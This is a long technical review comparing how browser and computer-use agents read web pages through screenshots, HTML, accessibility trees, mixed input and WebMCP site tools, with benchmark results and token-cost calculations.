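In early 2024, general-purpose models were very bad at locating controls in screenshots. Cheng and colleagues built a test called ScreenSpot, with over 1,200 instructions and more than 600 screenshots of phones, desktop programs and websites. A model gets an item right if its click falls inside a box around the target. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, scored 16.2%, and Qwen-VL, an open model, scored 5.2%.

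To improve Qwen-VL, Cheng and colleagues needed many examples that combined a screenshot s, a description x of an element in it, and that element's location y. Web pages are an easy source because an element's text and position can be read from the browser. The researchers took about 300,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. From each page they collected elements with visible text and elements with a `title` attribute, which the browser shows when the mouse hovers over them. The model learned to predict the location from the description, p(y | s, x), and the description from the location, p(x | s, y).

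Data from phones and general image tasks brought the training set to about a million examples. The resulting model, SeeClick, scored 53.4% on ScreenSpot. On websites, it found 55.7% of the text targets but only 32.5% of the icons and widgets.

Screenshot models therefore learn from the same markup that their advocates distrust. Errors in the markup matter less in training, because one wrong label among a million examples does little harm, whereas a wrong label on the page an agent is using can make it press the wrong button.

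Gou and colleagues found the descriptions in earlier training data too uniform. People may refer to a button by its appearance (a hollow heart), its position (below the shirt) or its function (adding the shirt to favourites). They used rules and language models to generate descriptions of all three kinds, and combined them with existing datasets to cover 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots. Trained on this data, UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot. A later version with a newer and much larger base model scored 89.4%, and found 87.9% of icons and widgets on websites. The gains from Gou and colleagues' own web data began to diminish after about 100,000 screenshots. Further examples mainly helped with less common elements, such as radio buttons, and with very small text.

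UGround only locates elements on the screen, so it needs a second model to decide what to do. In the first tests, GPT-4 looked at the screenshot and described its target, and UGround turned the description into coordinates. On saved pages from more than 100 websites, the pair chose the right element 44.8% of the time. GPT-4 alone was right 42.3% of the time when it was given the screenshot and picked from a short list of HTML elements. On live websites, the pair completed 23.1% of tasks, compared with 21.1% for an agent that read HTML. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4, the HTML agent completed more tasks than the pair, 22.1% compared with 19.2%.

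These differences are small and go both ways, so screenshots performed about as well as HTML in the live tests. The HTML agent read hundreds of elements at a time rather than a carefully trimmed page. Most of the pair's failures came from planning, and more accurate clicking wouldn't have prevented them. Often the first model had described the wrong element.

Cheng and colleagues' training method also had a weakness. It compared the model's answer with the correct answer as text, so it didn't directly measure how far a click was from its target. If the correct value is 0.49, 0.48 and 0.59 each have one wrong digit, but the second is ten times as far off. A click near the edge of a button would also differ from the stored answer, even if it worked.

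Researchers are now trying other targets for training and testing. *Seg2Click* (2026) uses masks that mark the pixels relevant to an action. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) grades a click by its effect. On many websites, for example, clicking the words beside a checkbox ticks the box, but a test that accepts only clicks inside the small square would count that as a miss. One method the paper cites, GUI-Libra (2026), trains agents to reason as well as act, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions instead of showing it the right answers.

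### Results on whole tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. All the tested models received screenshots. The benchmark gives each model two scores. The full completion score counts only tasks the agent gets entirely right. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a study that uses the same tasks, defines this as a final score of exactly 1. The partial credit score rewards progress through checkpoints, about 27 per task. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit for the task but no credit for completing it.

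| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

The last row comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the developers' own report. Qwen-CUA-Max did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on full completion (21.2% against 20.6%) and slightly worse on partial credit (53.3% against 54.8%). The gap in full completion is less than one task out of 108.

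OSWorld 2.0 found that agents generally handled individual actions well. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, or didn't check their work. If so, better clicking would help little with these long tasks. But the agents didn't rely on the mouse alone. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and files, and Opus 4.7 split its budget about equally between those and the graphical interface.

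OS-Omni is a better test of screenshots by themselves. Its desktop prompts tell the model to work out coordinates from the screenshot, and its harness blocks shell commands and clipboard shortcuts. The 48 web tasks follow the same basic rules in Chrome or Chromium, with some instructions specific to the browser:

| | Web tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.3% |
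| People | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% |

The people had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. Each task is worth about 2 points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over them is about five tasks. This is good evidence that the best models can do a wide range of browser work from screenshots alone.

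It is weaker evidence about live websites, because Shen and colleagues built all the sites used in the 48 tasks themselves. Their mock shop has no real customers or payments, and its layout doesn't change overnight. They also haven't published results for the same tasks with accessibility trees, so text might have worked as well or better, particularly for the models at the bottom of the table. In Takeshita and colleagues' experiment, a mid-sized open model completed more than twice as many tasks with a plain accessibility tree as with screenshots.

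Shen and colleagues are less confident than the OSWorld 2.0 team that agents have mastered clicking. They list visual errors, such as clicking a neighbouring control, among the four most common groups of failures. These errors are especially noticeable in crowded documents and diagrams.

### Small controls and long pages

Anthropic reports that Claude clicks reliably on ordinary buttons and input fields at the recommended image sizes. Checkboxes, dropdown arrows and small switches are harder. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen is only about 5 pixels across after the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 720.

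Developers have responded mainly by building models that accept larger images. SeeClick resized each screenshot to 448 by 448 pixels, about 200,000 in all. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million pixels, with a maximum of 2,576 on the longer side. The 2,560-by-1,440 screen in the slider example just fits within both limits, so the handle can stay 12 pixels wide.

Larger images use more tokens, so some developers will still prefer small ones. With small images, Claude can ask to zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks. If it zooms in on a quarter of the screen's width and receives that area as an image 1,280 pixels wide, the handle is 24 pixels across. A developer can also enlarge the page in the browser, although less of it then fits in the window.

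An agent can sometimes use the keyboard instead of the mouse. It can reach a checkbox with the Tab key and tick it with the space bar, and many sliders respond to the arrow keys. Anthropic recommends the keyboard for very small targets. It found no consistent benefit from sending the screenshot in separate tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it. The harness can also draw numbered boxes around the controls (Set-of-Marks), but it needs some way to find the controls first.

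Long pages remain a problem even at higher resolution. A 7,200-pixel page is ten times as tall as a 720-pixel window, so an agent has to scroll nine times to see it all. Yang and colleagues removed the scroll command from AgentOccam because agents used it aimlessly, but an agent that works from screenshots needs it.

Agents can finish tasks in fewer turns when they issue commands in batches. In OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 needed about 190 turns per task when it could issue only one command at a time. With batches it needed 103, even though it issued more than twice as many commands, and its full completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. Fewer turns save time and make the page less likely to change while the model is deciding. But scrolling moves everything on the page, so an agent usually needs a new screenshot before it can click on something that has just come into view.

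The agent also has to remember what it has scrolled past. By default, OS-Omni gives the model the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. If each step scrolls down by one window, the model can no longer see the top of the page when it reaches the fifth window. The leading models did well on the web tasks despite this limit, but comparing items at opposite ends of a long page would be a harder test.

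One reason for a web agent to work from screenshots alone, even when the browser can supply page text, is that a model that learns to use screens can apply the skill to other programs. UGround's training data included no desktop screenshots, yet the model found 82.5% of the text targets and 63.6% of the icons and widgets in ScreenSpot's desktop programs. An agent that never leaves the browser benefits much less from this. For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic recommends its browser tool, which can use page text as well as screenshots.

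## The case for combining inputs and adding direct tools

The filtered text of the library's photograph shop listed three prices and two "Buy" buttons without showing which price belonged to which button. A screenshot makes the pairing clear because each button sits under its own price. But the screenshot omits link destinations and everything below the window, and it gives the model no exact ID to cite. Advocates of mixed input favor using both forms of the page, since the browser can produce both and one often contains information the other lacks.

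In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for combining inputs after a year of running a browser agent at FillApp, a company Vardanyan founded. Date pickers are the main example. In October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser, which seemed to be working from screenshots, often failed to pick the right day in a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, and some attempts lasted minutes. An agent that reads accessibility trees can fail on a similar calendar because even well-known form builders leave its control buttons unlabelled. Newer models may well click more accurately than Atlas did, but the labels would still be missing.

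### Three ways to combine text and images

In Vardanyan's own design, the harness sends a fresh accessibility tree after every action, and the model can call `take_screenshot` when the text isn't enough. If the model needs to click something that appears in the screenshot but not in the tree, the harness passes the screenshot to a second model, which returns a list of clickable regions with entries such as `ref=5 "14 November"`. The main model can then cite reference 5 as it would any other element.

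Most steps use little compute this way, since they involve only text. The risk is that the model may not request a screenshot when it needs one. If a canvas map leaves no trace in the tree, for example, there is little to indicate that a screenshot would help. The second model is also a weak point. Vardanyan suggests Gemini 2.5 Pro for this role but reports that it can't reliably place boxes on dense grids of small elements, such as date pickers.

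Other harnesses send the tree and a screenshot at every step, so the model doesn't have to request a screenshot, but it still has to match the elements in one to those in the other. In the photograph shop, the text lists `[33] button 'Buy'` and `[36] button 'Buy'`, and the screenshot shows two identical green buttons. The model can see which button is below the £18 price, but it has to assume that the buttons are in the same order on the screen as in the text. They usually are, although a designer can use style rules to display elements in a different order from the markup.

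Set-of-Marks removes the guesswork by printing the IDs on the picture. The harness runs a script in the page to collect the links, buttons, form fields and other elements that seem to respond to a click. For each one, it asks the browser for a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains the element. It discards anything outside the window, numbers the rest, and draws each box and its number on the screenshot. It also keeps a table that links the numbers to the elements in the DOM:

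```
number   element         left   top   width   height
33       button "Buy"    160    480   96      40
36       button "Buy"    560    480   96      40
```

The number 36 appears under £18, and the model outputs `click 36`. The harness looks up that row in the table and either clicks the centre of the box, at (608, 500), or has the browser click the element directly. On a Mac with two pixels to each browser unit, the harness has to double the table's positions and sizes when it draws the box, but not when it clicks.

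The method works best on pages with few controls. Vardanyan found that on a date picker the numbers overlapped and hid the days, so the model could no longer read the calendar. FillApp also tried laying a grid over the screenshot so that the model could answer with a cell such as "4x7". Vardanyan abandoned this because a grid fine enough for 24-pixel buttons covered the page in lines and labels.

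### SCUBA's mixed input

Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *SCUBA*, compared agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, web software that companies use to keep track of customers and sales. They based the tasks on interviews with people who use it at work. The mixed-input agents received a Set-of-Marks screenshot of the browser window, along with a text list of the numbered elements. For the library's job listing, that list would look like this:

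```
[0] <button Apply/>
[1] <a Full description/>
```

These agents had 19 commands. They could click or type by number, open web addresses, read and write files, and send a question about the page to another model together with its HTML. The screenshot agents saw the whole desktop and had 15 commands, mostly for moving the mouse to coordinates and pressing keys. Dai and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 both ways:

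| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mixed input | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Tasks completed, with demonstrations | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Steps per task | 24.1 | 35.2 |
| Tokens per task | 353,000 | 458,000 |
| Minutes per task | 11.3 | 8.0 |

The last three rows are for agents without demonstrations. The demonstrations were short written plans that the researchers prepared from recordings of people doing the same task or a similar one. With a plan, the screenshot agent caught up. Perhaps the text labels had mainly helped the model navigate unfamiliar software, and a plan did that just as well.

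The comparison holds little constant besides the model and the tasks. The mixed-input agents ran in a modified version of Browser Use, which prompts the model to check whether its previous step worked, and they had commands that the screenshot agents lacked. Without demonstrations, GPT-5 completed 51.3% of the tasks with mixed input and 39.0% with screenshots, but those two agents also used different frameworks.

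On a Salesforce form, the agent had to press an arrow to add an item to a list. Working from the screenshot, Claude clicked on the word "Add" instead of the arrow, and nothing happened. Its history recorded the click but not the result, so it continued as if the item were in the list. With mixed input, it only had to output `click_element(index=121)` to press the arrow.

The arrow had a number only because Dai and colleagues had rewritten the script that finds clickable elements. Browser Use's standard script missed the arrow, so an agent using that script would have seen it in the screenshot without a number. The agent also had no command for clicking by coordinate. Dai and colleagues say this made the task impossible, and they doubt that any one script could find every control on every website. A harness can allow for missed controls by accepting coordinates as well as numbers, as Anthropic's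 browser tool does. The agent can then still try to click a control without a number, although it is harder to hit.

### The WebGames result

WebGames is a set of 53 browser challenges that test perception, planning and the use of controls. Vardanyan reports that FillApp's agent completed 45 of them, or about 85%. People scored 95.7%, and the best agent in the benchmark's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Browser Use, scored about 50%.

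The 35-point gap between the two agents can't be attributed to mixed input alone, because FillApp's agent also had its own commands, prompts and memory, and could send several actions at once. Vardanyan doesn't name the model behind the score, so part of the gap may come from a stronger model. A controlled test of mixed input would run the same agent with the screenshot command switched off, then again with screenshots alone. Vardanyan reports neither run. The score also comes from the founder of the company whose product it measures.

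Five of the eight failed challenges needed very fine vision, such as matching colours or copying a pattern pixel by pixel. Two were arcade games that needed reactions in under a second, but the agent took three to five seconds per action. The last needed control over the speed of the mouse. The agent could ask for a screenshot in all eight, so having an image available wasn't enough. Vardanyan attributes seven of the failures to current models seeing too imprecisely or responding too slowly, which conflicts with the paper's claim that model capability doesn't limit browser agents.

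### When inputs distract or disagree

More input can make an agent worse. A model that reads a long tree, a crowded screenshot and a list of tools may miss the one line it needs, and every addition uses more tokens per step. In SCUBA, however, Claude used about 13% more tokens per step with mixed input than with screenshots, but 23% fewer in total because it needed far fewer steps.

To reduce distraction, Vardanyan keeps only the latest tree and shortens it. If the tree exceeds a limit (50,000 characters, for example), a small, cheap model selects the parts relevant to the user's request. It keeps forms and buttons but cuts a list of fifty products to the first five. A note in the text marks what is missing, and the main model can retrieve it. On one long task, this cut the total cost by 57%, even though the main model made 34% more calls. Vardanyan doesn't report whether it changed the success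 rate. It would work badly for finding the cheapest of the fifty products unless the main model retrieved the other forty-five.

Two inputs can also contradict each other, for example when a banner appears after the harness captures the tree but before it takes the screenshot. Capturing both together makes this less likely. FillApp's harness also puts a version number in front of each reference, so that `1:10` means element 10 in the first snapshot. Once there is a second snapshot, the harness rejects any command that uses `1:10`, because a "Delete" button may now have the number that "Cancel" had before.

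Other contradictions come from the page itself, as when the tree lists an "Apply" button that a cookie banner covers in the screenshot. The harness can settle the question without the model by asking the browser which element is on top at the button's centre:

```js
document.elementFromPoint(640, 640)
```

If the answer is "Accept all", the harness can mark "Apply" as covered in the text.

### Batches, scripts and saved snapshots

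Page text that covers the whole page also lets an agent do more in one step, such as filling in fields far below the visible window, because it already has their references. Vardanyan tested this with GPT-5.1 on a 28-field form. Filling in one field at a time took 38 calls and 245 seconds, while sending the fields in batches took 10 calls and 105 seconds. The test covered only one form, and batching is safe only if one answer doesn't change the questions that follow.

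Scripts go further. The Chrome DevTools Protocol, which BrowserGym uses to read pages, can also run JavaScript inside them, through a command called `Runtime.evaluate`. An agent could buy the £18 photograph like this:

```js
[...document.querySelectorAll('.card')]
  .find(card => card.textContent.includes('£18'))
  .querySelector('button').click()
```

The script finds the first card that contains "£18" and clicks its button. It needs no ID or coordinates, but the model must already have the site's name for these containers, `card`. The model must also write the condition carefully, since "£18" would match a £180 print that came earlier on the page. A click sent this way goes straight to the button, even if a banner covers it. That can save the agent a step, but it can also make it skip a warning meant for the user. The protocol can also send ordinary mouse events, which hit whatever is on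 top.

If an agent has access to files, the harness can save the full page snapshot to disk and give the model only the file's name. The model can then search the file for "£18", for example, and read only the twenty lines around the match. A tree of 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the prompt until the model opens it. But the model has to choose the right search terms, as it does with Playwright's search command.

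### Functions that a website offers to agents

So far the agent has had to work out how to use a page built for people. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let the site offer functions made for agents. According to Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft specification, a page registers each function as a tool with a name, a description, a schema (a formal list of the inputs it expects) and the code to run. The library could register one for job applications:

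```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "submit_application",
  description: "Apply for an open post at the library.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      postId:   { type: "integer" },
      fullName: { type: "string" },
      email:    { type: "string", format: "email" }
    },
    required: ["postId", "fullName", "email"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
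  execute: async (input) => sendApplication(input)
});
```

The browser gives the model the tool's name, description and schema. The model returns the tool's name and three values: 1042, "Ana Reyes" and an email address. The page's code then sends the application through the user's logged-in session. The model doesn't need to find a button or work out whether the form has separate fields for first and last names. The setting `readOnlyHint: false` indicates to the agent that the tool may change something.

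The list of tools can change as the agent works, so the harness has to keep it up to date like any other observation. Cloudflare's *WebMCP* documentation demonstrates this with a hotel site. The agent calls `search_location` with "Paris", and the results page loads with a new tool for filtering the results. After choosing a hotel, the agent calls `complete_booking` with the guest's name and email. That tool waits until a person presses a confirmation button on the page.

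Chrome for Developers (2026) promises better accuracy and reliability from WebMCP but gives no figures. Farolino (2026), a WebMCP developer at Google, cites studies by independent developers in which it was "3-8x cheaper" in tokens and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. Some savings are plausible because one call replaces a series of clicks and the page captures between them, but their size depends on the task and on how efficiently the competing agent reads pages. Farolino cited these figures while arguing for WebMCP to standards reviewers, and they are much weaker evidence than a published test of one model on the same tasks with and without the tools.

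WebMCP is still an experimental draft, and it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. Websites can sign up to use it with Chrome visitors in a trial that began with Chrome 149. According to Chrome's *Intent to Experiment*, the trial is scheduled to run until version 156, with general release estimated for 157. An unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, also lists a trial in Edge. Web Platform DX's browser support table, *document.modelContext*, shows no default support in Chrome, Edge, Firefox or Safari.

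The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, had not given its verdict by 20 August, according to minutes of the Web Machine Learning Community Group (2026). Mozilla was interested but waiting to see what happens, according to notes in W3C TAG's *Incubation*. Farolino later said Mozilla supported the JavaScript version.

Apple's Safari team opposes the proposal. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the team's Mike Wyrzykowski, who argues that if agents can't use a page, its owner should fix the HTML and ARIA labels. That would also help disabled visitors, while separate tools would help only agents. A longer extract in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* adds that the model still has to choose a tool by its name and description, and that nothing guarantees the tool will work as described.

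The second point is true, but it also applies to buttons, since a site can label any button "Apply" whatever it does. The first is harder to answer. Farolino replies that Mac programs are known for good accessibility, yet Apple's Siri operates them only through functions their developers declare. WebAIM's rising error counts also suggest that site owners won't repair their markup just because they can. But an owner who hasn't labelled a button may not write a tool for it either.

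The most practical objection to direct tools is that they exist only where someone builds them, and an agent can't find out whether a site has any until it visits. Large platforms can quickly add tools to many sites. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Shopify has put ten tools on every storefront that uses its Liquid template language. Individual shop owners didn't have to write them. Cloudflare is testing a way to add tools as pages pass through its network, without changes to the site's own code.

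Even on those storefronts, the tools don't cover everything. Shopify's checkout tool takes the shopper to the checkout page but doesn't complete the purchase. In August, OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app, although Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* notes that users on Enterprise plans don't have it. On a page without a suitable tool, ChatGPT goes back to clicking and typing.

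## How much of the page's code should the model read?

Most pages have no tools for agents, so the harness still has to choose how much of each page to send. For the library's application form, it could send the full DOM text, with every container, class name and hidden field, or a much shorter accessibility tree. According to *Web$hell* (2026), full browser output is so long and noisy that it uses up much of the text a model can take in at once, but extracting clean text can remove the structure and attributes an agent needs to operate buttons and input fields.

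For several years, researchers mostly trimmed a page's HTML before giving it to a model, partly because they couldn't test using the full code. *WorkArena* reported that its pages' HTML ran to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens, even without scripts and styles, so its agents read only accessibility trees on those pages. Some models can now accept a million tokens, and the strongest may be able to use code that trimming would remove.

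### Eleven models with and without HTML

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received the page as an accessibility tree, as HTML, or as the tree with a screenshot. It tested them on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks made up of 33 types with ten versions of each. The tasks run on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests and other internal work. Every agent named its targets by element ID and had at most 15 steps per task.

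| Tasks completed | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | No image input |
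| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7% | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | No image input |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.2% | No image input |

"Effort" and "thinking budget" are settings for how much reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The eleventh model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B, also did worse with HTML.

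GPT-5.1 at high effort completed 58 more of the 330 tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while gpt-oss-20b completed 62 fewer. With this many tasks, chance can easily move the difference between two scores by about four percentage points, or 13 tasks, so both results are far too large to be luck. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that capable models should get HTML and weaker ones the accessibility tree.

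The paper treats proprietary models as the more capable group and open models as the less capable one, but there are exceptions in both groups. OpenAI's o3-mini is proprietary but scored 7.6 points lower with HTML, and the paper suggests this is probably because it handles long inputs poorly. Two open models did better with HTML, though Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct completed only nine more tasks and Llama-3.1-8B only four more.

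A model's score with the tree also doesn't reliably predict whether HTML will help it. With the tree, gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with its large budget (46.7% against 45.5%). HTML then raised Gemini's score by 11.2 points and lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 7.9. This may be because the models differ in how well they use long inputs, but the experiment doesn't measure that separately.

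More reasoning increased the benefit of HTML for GPT-5.1 (from 8.8 points to 17.5) and for Gemini (from 6.0 to 11.2). For gpt-oss-20b, HTML fell further behind the accessibility tree. Going from low to high effort raised that model's score from 20.0% to 46.4% with the tree, but only from 18.2% to 27.6% with HTML.

The two texts also differed in format. The tree showed nesting with indentation and the HTML showed it with tags, so some models might have just been better at reading tags. To check, Enomoto and colleagues reran four models with the other format. GPT-5.1 scored 60.0% when the tree was written with tags, so format accounts for about 4 points of its 17.5-point gain. Gemini's gain depended much more on format, since it scored 48.2% with indented HTML, only 2.7 points above the indented tree. The two gpt-oss models did worse with HTML in either format.

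Format therefore doesn't reverse the result for any of these models, and GPT-5.1 still gains a lot from HTML. For Gemini, most of the apparent benefit of HTML may come from the tags. In all six cases where a model read the same content with and without tags, it did better with them, so a developer who keeps the accessibility tree might gain a few points just by printing it with tags.

### Most of the gain comes from lists

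The results by type of task show what HTML was useful for. These are the tasks each model gained or lost when it read HTML instead of the tree, converted from percentages:

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.1, high effort | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a list | 60 | +29 | +39 | +3 |
| Sorting a list | 60 | +22 | 0 | −7 |
| Reading charts on a dashboard | 40 | +10 | +5 | +1 |
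| Filling in a form | 50 | −6 | +4 | −18 |
| Navigating menus | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 10 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | +2 | 0 | −37 |

Filtering and sorting account for 51 of GPT-5.1's 58 extra tasks, and filtering alone accounts for 39 of Claude's 48. These tasks are awkward on ServiceNow. To filter a list, the agent has to open a hidden menu, add up to five conditions and fill in each one. In the original *WorkArena* experiments, where the agents read accessibility trees, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 completed no filtering tasks. The paper attributes this to a non-standard control.

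So the result partly reflects how badly the accessibility tree describes one company's list controls. On pages where the tree already names the fields and buttons an agent needs, as it usually does on an order page, adding HTML barely helped the strong models and made the weak one much worse. A company whose agent only orders laptops from the catalogue would pay for the extra text and gain little.

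### Covered buttons and invented IDs

Enomoto and colleagues propose an explanation based on the errors agents made. They counted the actions that Playwright rejected and sorted them by cause. In one kind of error, the agent tried to click an element that another element covered. In another, the agent used an ID that didn't exist on the page.

The HTML in these experiments included layout data that an ordinary tree leaves out, such as the `z-index`, a number that sets which of two overlapping elements is in front. If the library's cookie banner has a `z-index` of 1000 and the "Apply" button has 1, a model that reads both numbers can work out that the banner may be in the way and close it first. Blocked clicks were rarer with HTML in every model examined, and the drop was largest in the stronger ones.

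gpt-oss-20b invented IDs much more often when it read HTML, but GPT-5.1 invented about as many as before. Gemini invented many more with its small thinking budget but not with its large one. The model and the page text were the same in both cases, so the improvement has to come from the extra reasoning.

The part about stacking order is still a guess. Enomoto and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the `z-index` values and run GPT-5.1 again. They also didn't try an accessibility tree with the same layout data added. If covered buttons are the main problem, a harness can mark them in the tree with a few extra tokens.

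The same team's next paper, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), examines which pieces of the HTML an agent needs. The researchers took successful runs and had the model report which pieces it relied on at each step. A piece could be an element's text, its tag or one of its attributes. They deleted those pieces and let the agent continue. If it then failed twice, they narrowed the deletion to the smallest group of pieces that still made it fail.

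On WorkArena, that group averaged fewer than two pieces. The page might have 50,000 tokens, but the step usually depended on one label or attribute. The group included an element's text in 18 of 59 cases, a `value` attribute in 13, an `id` in 10 and a `class` in 6. Developers use `id` and `class` to name elements for their own code, and the accessibility tree normally omits these names. A model that finds an unlabelled box with `id="filter-value-2"` can guess what to type there, which may be why HTML helped so much with filtering.

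Stacking order isn't among the five attributes that mattered most. The method could have missed stacking order, because it began with the attributes the models reported using, and an agent that avoids a covered button may not mention why.

### What HTML costs

GPT-5.1 at high effort read an average of 6,720 tokens per step with the tree, 7,446 with the tree and a screenshot, and 56,653 with HTML. HTML thus used 8.4 times as many tokens as the tree, but it also completed more tasks. The fairer figure is the number of tokens per completed task:

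tokens per completed task = tokens per step × steps per task ÷ success rate

If every task takes ten steps, the tree uses about 120,000 tokens per completed task (67,200 ÷ 0.558). HTML uses about 773,000 (566,530 ÷ 0.733), or 6.4 times as many. The tree with a screenshot uses about 125,000.

Each additional success takes even more tokens. Over all 330 tasks, HTML would use about 165 million more input tokens than the tree and complete 58 more tasks, or about 2.8 million extra tokens for each one. That may be worthwhile if an employee would otherwise have to finish the job by hand, but it's hard to justify for routine clicks.

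The ten-step assumption probably makes HTML look somewhat worse than it is, because an agent that fails may keep going until it reaches the 15-step limit, and the agent with HTML failed less often. The figures also leave out the reasoning the model writes, which providers charge for separately.

A screenshot adds only about 730 tokens per step. GPT-5.1 completed 13 more tasks with screenshots, using about 184,000 extra tokens for each additional task. That is efficient if the gain is real, but a difference of 13 tasks is within the range of chance, and Claude gained only four. Two older tests found no benefit. GPT-4o scored 41.8% on WorkArena with a marked-up screenshot and 42.7% without. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 calendar tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with a screenshot added. That benchmark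 left out full HTML because it uses far more tokens, which helps explain why comparisons like GPT-5.1's are rare.

Prompt caching can lower these costs. A provider stores the work it did on the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input can cost about a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, a cached HTML page of 56,653 tokens would cost about as much as 5,665 new tokens, which is less than an uncached tree would cost.

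But the match has to run unbroken from the beginning of the prompt. If the harness puts the page after a growing list of past actions, each new action changes the text before the page, and the provider has to process the whole page again. Putting the page first helps only while the page stays the same. In the recorded tasks that Kwon and Lee analysed, 22% of consecutive actions led to a new page, and about half of the rest added or removed elements, so at most about 41% of steps would leave the code unchanged.

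*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching, but with research agents that ran web searches. Most of the saving came from caching 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of each prompt. A browser agent also has fixed instructions, which make up a much larger share of a short prompt than of a long one. If 3,000 tokens of each prompt are instructions and only those are cached, each step costs the equivalent of 4,020 uncached tokens with the tree and 53,953 with HTML. Caching would therefore raise the ratio of HTML's cost to the tree's from 8.4 to 13.4.

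Long pages also slow the agent down. In the team's second paper, the open model Qwen3.5-122B took 65.7 seconds per step with full HTML. A small program that cut the HTML to about a fifth of its length reduced this to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original success rate. The researchers had tuned the program on the same 33 types of task, so it would need tuning again for another site.

Trimming a page can take more time than it saves. Enomoto and colleagues timed FocusAgent, in which a language model reads the page and picks out the relevant elements. With the large open model they used for this, trimming took 106 seconds per WorkArena page, longer than a full step takes without trimming. For another method, Agent-E, the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) found no figures for how many tokens the filter saves or how long it takes to run.

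### Keeping a record of earlier pages

Developers also have to decide how many old pages the harness should keep. Vardanyan discards every accessibility tree except the latest. *Read More, Think More* tested alternatives, all with accessibility trees. The version that used the fewest tokens kept a record of the last nine steps but included only the characters that had changed since the step before.

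| Record of earlier pages | Tokens per step (GPT-5.1) | GPT-5.1, high effort | o3-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.5 Flash, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,720 | 55.8% | 39.7% | 28.5% |
| Last four steps in full | 26,184 | 58.8% | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| Last nine steps in full | 39,011 | 58.8% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
| Last nine steps, changes only | 13,670 | 58.8% | 46.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.1 gained the same three points from all three records, and the record of changes used about a third as many tokens as nine full pages. Three points is only ten tasks, so a single model's gain could be chance. But full history helped all nine model settings tested, and the record of changes helped eight, so some benefit is likely. Relying on changes alone may be risky, though, because Gemini with its small budget gained less than half as much from them as from full pages.

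History seems to help by stopping agents from repeating themselves. Agents succeeded more often in settings where they repeated their previous action less, and adding history tended to reduce the repetition. An agent that has just pressed "Add" on a filter can see from the history that a new condition appeared, so it doesn't press "Add" again.

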